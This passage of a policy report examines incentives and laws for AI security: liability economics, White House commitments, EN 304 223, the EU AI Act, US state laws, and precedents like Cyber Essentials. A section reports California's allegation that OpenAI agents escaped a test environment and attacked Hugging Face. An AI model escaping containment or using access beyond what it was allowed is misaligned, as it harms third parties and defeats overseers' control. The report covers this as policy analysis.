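Much of the damage from an AI breach falls on customers and other outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which the total damage is (1 + *e*) times the firm's own loss, where *e* is the ratio of others' losses to the firm's. In the example, the developer loses £1 million and everyone else loses £4 million, so *e* is 4. The model covers firms that deploy AI, so system operators have the same reason as developers to spend too little on security.

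Victims could try to recover their losses from the developer, but they would have to connect the harm to something the developer did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from data poisoning can be all three. A customer who loses money months after an attack would have to discover that someone poisoned the model and then show that the developer should have prevented it.

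A small developer may also be unable to pay its share. If the firm in the example had only £300,000 in assets, it could lose no more than that. Cutting the risk by two percentage points would then be worth £6,000 to it instead of £20,000.

In a competitive market, following a standard can reduce a developer's sales. EN 304 223 requires a security test before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Few customers ask for compliance, and most cannot see how secure a product is, so the delay could easily lose the developer more sales than compliance brings in.

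Sometimes one party pays for a security measure and another gets nearly all the benefit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software ("tools"). Suppose an agent tries to buy a ticket through an airline's booking system. To be sure that a person authorised the purchase, the airline would have to check every step by which that person's authority reached the agent. The airline would pay for these checks, but the agent's user would benefit most, because they could trace and dispute what the agent did.

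According to Surapani and colleagues, the same split slowed adoption of the certificates that secure web connections and of systems that verify who sent an email. They also expect developers to work around a secure method if it is harder to use than an insecure one. They make these points in a short passage without data, and say a full economic analysis is still needed. But if a tool operator gets almost none of the benefit, even an inexpensive measure may not be worth adopting.

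### Making developers pay for more of the harm

A government can change the developer's decision through liability, which makes the developer pay after harm occurs, or through regulation, which sets requirements beforehand. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies this distinction from information security research to AI supply chains.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends starting with liability. If firms that deploy AI had to bear the expected cost of the harm it causes, checking their systems would become worth the money. Because some firms could not pay, it also suggests compulsory insurance or capital requirements for commercial agents above a set level of autonomy. To set premiums, insurers would need good data on how often AI systems fail.

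A firm can also respond to greater liability by hiring lawyers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that both insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Cyber insurance provides some evidence of this.

In the example, if the developer's share of the loss rose to 50%, complying would leave it £10,000 a year better off. But suppose a lawyer could get the share back down to 20% for £30,000 a year. The developer's expected loss would fall from £125,000 to £50,000, leaving it £45,000 better off after the fee. It would hire the lawyer, and at that share complying would again not be worth the cost.

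*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against giving firms blanket immunity from liability in exchange for certification against a standard. Immunity would persuade the original developer, with its 20% share, to comply, because it would spend £50,000 to avoid its whole expected loss of £50,000 and gain £10,000 from sales. But the developer would then have no financial reason to reduce the remaining 3% risk, which would still cost other people an expected £150,000 a year.

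### What happened to the White House promises

Companies might keep security promises that nobody enforces, because breaking them would be embarrassing. The best evidence comes from the United States, where 16 AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

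The three indicators for the commitment to protect model weights were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two indicators each.

Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. If their other results are correct, the lower figure must be right. Eleven companies met no indicators, three met two each, and Amazon and Google met one each, which makes eight of a possible 48, or 17%.

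A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company could score zero and still protect its weights well. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and publishing some details would help attackers. The commitment was also a poor fit for a few signatories that largely did not develop models.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the low scores on another security commitment, to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme works best if outsiders know about it. The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. By contrast, all 16 companies had published information on what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This roughly fits the inequality, since describing a model's abilities helps to sell it.

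The study does not show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because it has no figures for what they would have done otherwise. It also doesn't compare them with companies under a legal duty. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the results may reflect the lack of monitoring as much as the fact that the promises were voluntary. Still, these companies had made a public promise to a government. EN 304 223 has no signatories, so a developer that ignores it breaks no promise and risks less embarrassment.

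### Why some firms secure AI anyway

Five companies published some evidence of protecting their model weights, even though they faced no fine for not doing so. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scored an average of 74% across all the commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories, which include all six members, already worked in ways that fitted the commitments.

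Reputation could also explain part of the difference. A well-known developer that suffers a breach may lose customers as well as paying its share of the damage. In the example, if a breach would also cost the developer more than £1 million in lost business, complying would be worth the money even with no penalty. A firm with few customers and no reputation would lose less business, so it has less reason to comply.

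An attack can also change the decision by changing what the firm believes about its risk. The developer in the example would comply if it thought the standard cut its yearly risk by more than four percentage points instead of two. A firm that has just had a breach, or seen a competitor have one, might well believe that.

Security firms report similar motives among their clients. According to DSIT, AI security providers that saw strong client interest most often said that clients wanted to protect themselves against data breaches. Providers of AI and software security also mentioned clients who wanted to protect their reputation. However, few AI security providers answered the question about why clients were interested.

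techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) says that its members already go beyond many of the proposals in the draft UK AI code, and that many of the sectors they work in offer commercial incentives for good security. Its examples are health, defence and financial services. These sectors also have strict security requirements, so they are poor evidence of what firms do when nobody makes them. techUK's members would also have to pay for any new rules.

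### What security firms say would help

AI security providers most often said that more client demand (71%, or 70% in DSIT's summary) and legislation (51%) would encourage them to offer more services.

These firms would profit from both. A law requiring developers to test their models would bring more business to companies that sell tests. The question was also about the providers' own services, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what would make developers comply.

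A law can create demand, so demand and legislation aren't really alternatives. Software security providers attributed low client interest partly to a lack of regulatory or contractual pressure. Individual AI security providers suggested two ways to increase that pressure without a general law. Buyers could require the UK AI code in procurement, as some already do with Cyber Essentials, or cyber insurers could demand certain measures.

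### The argument over making the UK code mandatory

When the UK government consulted on its draft code in 2024, some respondents wanted it to be compulsory from the start. BCS, the professional body for IT, recommended mandatory breach reporting and quarterly risk reports. *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (Penketh, 2024) quotes Steve Sands, chair of the BCS information security group, as saying that while such codes are voluntary, "a substantial part of the market will choose not to do it". Nicola Martin, chair of the BCS software testing group, thought small firms might ignore a voluntary code because they would see it as slowing innovation.

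Some techUK members similarly questioned whether a voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the firms that need it most, since well-informed firms are the most likely to follow it anyway. According to techUK, these members also pointed to earlier voluntary schemes that lacked resources or that firms ignored.

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* gives the government's reasons for starting with a voluntary code. The government wanted to understand the evidence better and build international agreement on the basic requirements before regulating. It also assessed each option for its effect on innovation, competition and barriers to new firms, and kept regulation "under consideration".

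DSIT also considered a form on which AI companies would tell customers what they had done to secure a product. It dropped the idea partly because of the burden on companies and partly because the form could have raised "potential liability concerns". Companies may well have worried that customers would use the form against them in court. But the risk of being sued would also have given companies a reason to do the work they described, and customers could have used the forms to compare products.

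After the consultation, DSIT acknowledged the calls for a mandatory code but cited the 80% support for its plan as a reason to continue. That figure is weak evidence against a mandate, because the question combined a voluntary code with a global standard, and someone who wanted compulsory rules could still see the plan as a useful first step. BCS, for example, answered yes and asked for a mandatory code in the same response.

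On a separate question, 64% of 98 respondents agreed with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives and 20% disagreed. Support for mandatory requirements was a "frequently cited" theme among those who disagreed, but by DSIT's definition that could mean as few as five people. So the consultation does not show how many respondents wanted a mandate.

DSIT also argued that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. But that cost is certain, while the attack may never happen and the loss would fall largely on other people. In the example, the £5 million breach costs 100 times as much as complying, but not complying is still the right choice for the developer's own interests.

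There are good arguments against an early mandate. AI changes quickly, and a law is harder to revise than a voluntary code. Rules that suit one kind of system may be wrong for another. For example, one techUK member objected that the draft code's logging requirements could be impossible to meet, or could invade users' privacy, when a model runs entirely on someone's phone and the developer never sees the data.

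A mandate can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a developer's product could cause at most £1 million of damage. Cutting the annual risk of a breach by two percentage points would save society at most £20,000 a year, so forcing the firm to spend £50,000 a year on compliance would waste at least £30,000 a year. New and small firms would suffer most, because compliance costs them much more per employee. A law that applied only to systems that could do serious damage would avoid most of this waste, though someone would have to decide which systems those are.

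According to DSIT, the UK government promised in January 2025 to set binding requirements for only the "handful" of companies that develop the most powerful models. That would leave the great majority of developers with a voluntary code.

According to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it would monitor the code's uptake and effectiveness to decide whether regulation was needed. In principle, the threat of regulation gives developers a reason to comply. But one firm's choice has almost no effect on whether the government regulates the whole industry, so each firm can leave compliance to others. The threat also depends on how many developers follow the code, which the government's published surveys don't measure.

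A law could also be years away. techUK estimates that the UK's earlier code for internet-connected devices took about eight years to become law. If the AI code took as long after its publication, developers would face no penalty under it until about 2033.

Ministers have since become more sceptical of relying on companies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government would consider how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment a week later to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation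 and an industry consultation to follow.

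## Which laws already require AI security, and which developers do they miss?

No regulator can fine a developer for ignoring EN 304 223. But some developers do have a legal duty to secure their AI, and the penalties can run to millions. These are the main laws on AI security, or on the security of software that may contain AI:

| Law | Who must comply | Security duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
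|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system resist attacks such as data poisoning | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
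| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Design products securely and fix vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027, with some reporting duties from September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of model weights | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
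| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could sway public opinion | August 2023 | Suspension of the service |

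The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for a large company, but the lower of the two for an SME. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for breaching Article 15, which is less than the £40,000 that the 12-person legal model firm would spend on its first year of compliance with EN 304 223. However, authorities can also take a non-compliant system off the market, which would hurt most start-ups far more than the fine.

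### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. EN 304 223 covers largely the same attacks, and the wording of *Article 15* is just as open to interpretation, since security measures have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the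 risks".

Another paragraph of Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) complains that Article 15 covers only the training of a model and ignores attacks on systems in use, such as model extraction. This seems wrong, because the article lists misleading inputs and confidentiality attacks, which target a finished model. She also complains that the requirements lack detail, which is fairer.

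The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, gave providers more time to meet the high-risk duties, partly because the standards meant to explain them were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

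The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her main objection is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change. But the delay matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to start security work this year, because nobody can fine the developer under Article 15 until the end of 2027.

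### What a harmonised standard does for a developer

A developer could try to work out for itself what "appropriate" security means, and then defend its answer to a regulator. A harmonised standard gives it an easier option. The process has several steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law.
2. A committee drafts it, and the national standards bodies comment and vote.
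3. The standards bodies publish it, and the Commission checks it against the law.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who have to show that the product breaks the law.

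Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. If the start-up follows a cited cybersecurity standard, a regulator who doubts the software's security has to show where it falls short of Article 15. Otherwise, the start-up has to show that its own approach complies. The standard remains voluntary, but ignoring it becomes riskier and probably more expensive. The difference is larger for some biometric systems, because providers that apply the harmonised standards can assess their own systems, while others have to pay an outside body to do it.

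A published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only once it is cited in the Official Journal. People often call a standard "harmonised" as soon as the standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that confusing the types can lead to misguided compliance strategies.

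### The cybersecurity standard that is still a draft

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies other than ETSI, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on their AI standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of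 EU standards for AI* (2026).

The cybersecurity standard will be EN 18282. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely. For each attack the article lists, the draft has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It also has sections on testing and acceptance criteria, and says it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. If the final version does provide them, compliance will be easier to test than with ETSI's requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". But providers that can't reasonably attain a technique can use another measure if they justify the choice in their documentation, so assessors will still have to use their judgement.

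The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves ordinary protections, such as password and server security, to other standards. A small firm without these protections would need a second standard. EN 304 223 includes some of them and is free, whereas DIN, Germany's standards body, charges from €149.80 for the draft alone (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

As of June 2026, the CEN-CENELEC catalogue listed the standard for publication on 12 January 2027, 12 days after the end-of-2026 target. That would leave nearly 11 months before the first high-risk duties apply, but the Commission still has to review and cite the standard in that time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several other standards were due only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards were late.

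Only one of the standards for the EU AI Act, on quality management, was out by October 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Citation can also be slow. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) records a complaint by an adviser from the business lobby BusinessEurope, at a hearing in March, that backlogs delay implementation and raise costs.

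### EN 304 223 has no special status under the Act

EN 304 223 does not give the same protection, even though it is a European Standard. The foreword to the draft of EN 18282 states that the Commission requested it, and an annex matches its clauses to the AI Act. ETSI's foreword to EN 304 223 mentions no such request, and the standard has no such annex. It lists the Act only as background reading that is "not required for conformance", and notes that a developer can also be a provider under the Act. The Estonian catalogue also links the standard to no directive or regulation.

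EU law can also make a standard compulsory by referring to it directly, as a Commission official told the March hearing. The AI Act doesn't do this for EN 304 223.

The standard can still help a provider comply. A developer that has recorded where its training data came from, tested its model and planned for incidents has evidence to show a regulator, and ETSI's mapping to the Act should help it find the relevant duties. ETSI also contributes to EN 18282, so some of the work for one standard will probably count towards the other. *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (Hallensleben, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the drafting committee, lists ETSI as a partner in the cybersecurity working group.

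### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which includes protecting the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider.

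These providers have no harmonised standard, and as of October the Commission had not asked for one, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice, which shows them how to comply, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do. Under the code, companies set their own security goal by naming the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A provider that doesn't sign the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

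### AI inside software and devices

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. A phone app with a built-in model or a camera that recognises faces can fall under it, and so can a cloud service that such a product needs to work. A chatbot that people only reach through a website generally doesn't.

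The Cyber Resilience Act has its own standards. The first was published on 18 November 2026 and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Under EU law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The developer therefore does not have to prove the same thing twice, and might comply mainly by following standards for ordinary products.

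### American laws that let developers write their own rules

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights and how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Smaller frontier developers only have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents.

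SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses standards but doesn't require it to adopt any particular one, so a paragraph about ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST could be enough. But the developer also has to comply with its own framework. If it promised there to follow EN 304 223, a voluntary standard, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to write that it "draws on" international standards instead.

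New York and Illinois follow the same model. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check each developer against its own framework, a developer that promises less will be easier to audit.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is also testing whether older, more general laws can punish a developer for poor safeguards. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in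 which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. It blames poor security practices for the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

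OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users instead, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and asks for court orders that would change how it works, which could matter more than the fines.

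In this report's terms, the case is mostly about AI safety, because OpenAI's own agents did the attacking. But some of the disputed safeguards also appear in EN 304 223, which requires developers to separate their development environments and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. If California wins, a developer sued after a breach might cite a published standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, and its opponents might cite the parts it skipped. This could matter to small developers too, because the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, has no revenue threshold. However, part of the case rests on OpenAI's public promises, so a developer that promised less would be harder to sue for deception.

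### The UK has no equivalent law

No UK law is specifically about the security of AI models. The closest is data protection law, which requires any organisation that handles personal data to secure it, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. This covers a developer that trains on customer records, but the law does not require developers to protect the weights of a model that contains no personal data.

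The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would not fill this gap. It extends existing rules for essential services, such as energy and water, to data centres and to larger firms that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. The bill would cover an AI developer if it ran one of these services or a regulator designated it, but not simply because it develops AI. The government's October amendment on AI security incidents would not require developers to follow the UK AI code either.

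### How China makes a voluntary standard hard to avoid

China's rules for generative AI come closest to making a security standard compulsory. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

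The measures don't specify how providers should do the assessment. A Chinese standards committee set out detailed requirements in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. Among other things, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. It is officially only recommended, but in practice a provider that wants to register must show the authorities the kind of results it describes, so a provider that ignores it may be unable to launch.

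This is good evidence that firms will use a standard when market access depends on it. It is weaker evidence about AI security in the sense of EN 304 223, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of the Chinese standard is about stopping a model from producing banned content. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

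### Legal duties mostly lead to other standards

None of these laws requires developers to follow EN 304 223, and few lead developers to use any international standard. China uses its own national standard, and the American states accept frameworks that developers write themselves. The EU prefers to build on international standards, but only where they fit its laws. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission asked for a new European standard instead.

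A developer that sells in several markets may therefore need different documents for each, which leaves less time for a voluntary standard. EN 304 223 could still serve as a shared base, since much of the evidence, such as inventories, test results and incident plans, would be the same in every market.

### Who falls outside

The laws leave out most small developers. The American laws exclude them by revenue and computing power, and Article 55 excludes them by computing power. Article 15 can apply to a firm of any size, but only if its system has a high-risk use, and probably only a minority of AI companies make such systems.

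The example firms from earlier sections show how much this leaves out. Suppose that they all sell in the EU, along with the start-up that ranks job applicants online:

| Developer | Article 15 of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| 12-person firm with an open model for contract work | No, drafting contracts is not a listed use | Possibly, because it earns money from support |
| Company that hosts a service to detect fraudulent payments | No, the Act exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring | Probably not, as it sells only an online service |
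| Retailer with a chatbot on its website | No | Probably not |
| Start-up that ranks job applicants online | Yes, from December 2027 | Probably not |

Only the start-up clearly has an AI-specific security duty, which applies in a year. Yet an attacker who poisoned the fraud detection model could let through thousands of stolen payments, and one who took over the retailer's chatbot might reach customer records. Data protection law would cover the records but not the payments.

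The laws will still affect some of these developers through their customers. Under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, a bank may only contract with technology suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. The fraud detection company would probably have to show its banks an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or something similar. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But that rule exempts most free and open-source components, so a small firm that releases its work as free, open-source software might not have to sign one.

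## What has made firms adopt other security standards?

EN 304 223 is too new to have an adoption record, and most AI developers will have no legal duty to follow any AI security standard for years. Three older schemes give some idea of how firms respond to a security standard when they only know about it, when customers ask for it, and when somebody enforces it.

| Scheme | What firms have to do | Began | Who can make a firm comply |
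|---|---|---|---|
| UK code for connected consumer devices | Build basic security into products such as cameras and smart speakers | 2018 | Nobody until April 2024, then a UK regulator |
| Cyber Essentials | Put five basic IT controls in place | 2014 | Customers, including the UK government for some contracts |
| PCI DSS | Protect payment card data | 2004 | Card companies, through merchants' banks |

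### Connected devices: a code that became law

The device code is the closest precedent, because the AI standard has taken the same route so far. The UK government published the code, a voluntary set of 13 guidelines, in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect in April 2024. The regulator can fine a manufacturer that breaches them up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

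Only three of the 13 guidelines became legal duties. Manufacturers may not ship devices with default passwords that are easy to guess, must publish a way to report security flaws, and must say how long they will supply updates.

According to techUK, the government legislated because firms did not follow the code. The first duties took effect five and a half years after the code's publication, so techUK's estimate of about eight years presumably includes the work done before publication. An AI law that took five and a half years would apply from mid-2030 rather than 2033.

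One of the three duties, having a vulnerability disclosure policy that tells outsiders how to report a flaw, is easy to check from outside the firm. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) report how many manufacturers have one in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*. Their company, Copper Horse, has done this count every year since 2018. It takes manufacturers from the best-seller lists of online shops around the world and looks for a policy on each one's website, so the figures don't depend on what firms say about themselves.

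| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | UK published the voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI published its specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI published the European Standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passed the PSTI Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Researchers greatly enlarged the sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | PSTI duties began in April |
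| 2025 | 40.5% | |

The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by more than four percentage points a year while the code was voluntary. Manufacturers made this real progress without a penalty, although they could expect a law because the government was already consulting on one in 2019. After four years, nearly three quarters still had no policy.

The largest jump, of almost 12 points, came in the year the duties began, but the law added almost nothing compared with the researchers' earlier forecast. In 2022 they extended the trend up to then and predicted just under 40% for 2025, almost exactly what they later found.

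That is probably too harsh. Manufacturers added to the sample in 2023 lowered the average, and the researchers' forecast for 2025 then fell below 35%. The actual figure was more than five percentage points above that forecast. The sample is also global, and the PSTI Act imposes no duty on manufacturers that do not sell in the UK.

A better test of the Act's effect is whether manufacturers did the specific things it requires. Their policies must give a contact address for reporting flaws and say when the person reporting one can expect a reply. According to Panesar and colleagues, the share of manufacturers with a policy that includes this timing more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. Of the 24 manufacturers already in the sample that adopted a policy between the last two counts, 20 included the timing. Some mention the Act by name. The Act explains these changes better than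 a general trend towards better security would.

The researchers also checked the popular brands on sale at a few large retailers:

| Location of retailers | Brands with a policy, 2024 | Brands with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Other European countries | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

The UK was ahead in both years, but the US improved most, even though no federal law requires such policies. One likely reason is that manufacturers that write a policy for British customers put it on a website that everyone can read. Another is that the researchers looked at no more than 15 brands per retailer in 2025, whereas the year before they had looked at 29 at Walmart, probably including more obscure ones.

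The law seems to work best where a few large retailers control what is on sale. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, every brand the researchers checked had a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK. On Walmart's American site, they found a GPS tracker with no brand name, so a regulator would struggle to identify whom to fine.

Panesar and colleagues also follow 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, and 44 of them had a policy. The PSTI Act covers only consumer products, so the law can't be the main reason. Business customers probably ask more questions than consumers do. The researchers chose these companies themselves, and the companies may be larger than the consumer brands, but the figure suggests demanding buyers can achieve at least as much as a law.

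A firm can have a disclosure policy even if nobody reads the reports. Tefal's product manuals directed people to a disclosure page that no longer loaded. Life360, which makes tracking tags, had a security contact file that had expired almost three years earlier.

### Cyber Essentials: what customers can achieve

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, access controls, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. Firms have to renew either certificate every year.

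The UK government began requiring the Cyber Essentials certificate for some of its contracts in 2014, the year the scheme started. These include contracts involving sensitive or personal information. However, under the government's purchasing rule *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, a supplier without the certificate can instead show that it has equivalent controls.

More than a decade later, few UK businesses hold the certificate, but DSIT found much higher uptake among large firms and a sharp rise in a single year:

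| Staff | Held the certificate, 2024/2025 | Held the certificate, 2025/2026 | Had heard of it, 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 250 or more | 21% | 35% | 64% |
| All businesses | 3% | 5% | 17% |

Low awareness limits uptake of the scheme. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that of 74 organisations that had never been certified, 64% had not heard of the scheme before a researcher contacted them. But awareness alone is not enough, since nearly half of the large firms that had heard of the scheme did not hold a certificate.

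Awareness also changed too little to explain the recent rise. DIGIT cites earlier government figures that put awareness at 59% among large firms and 14% among all businesses, only a few points below the latest figures. Customer demand changed more, as the share of large firms that require the certificate from their suppliers more than doubled in the same year.

Other things changed that year too, and the survey cannot separate their effects. Interviewees told Ipsos that high-profile attacks in the news had made their organisations take the risk more seriously. In October 2025, while the survey was under way, ministers wrote to the heads of the UK's largest companies and asked them to require Cyber Essentials from suppliers.

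The official evaluation has more direct evidence on motives. For Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), researchers surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse. They asked for the single main reason each had first obtained it:

| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% |
| To reassure customers about IT security | 19% |
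| A customer required it | 17% |
| To improve the organisation's own security | 16% |
| To attract new customers | 6% |
| Other reasons | 7% |

More than half of the organisations got certified because a contract or customer required it, and another quarter did so to reassure or attract customers. Among organisations with fewer than ten staff, only 9% gave their own security as their main reason for certifying. One very small business said of the government's approach that "asking nicely is not working".

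These answers explain why some organisations certified, but they do not explain why most never have. They do fit an earlier survey, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, in which 34% said they certified mainly because a public sector contract required it.

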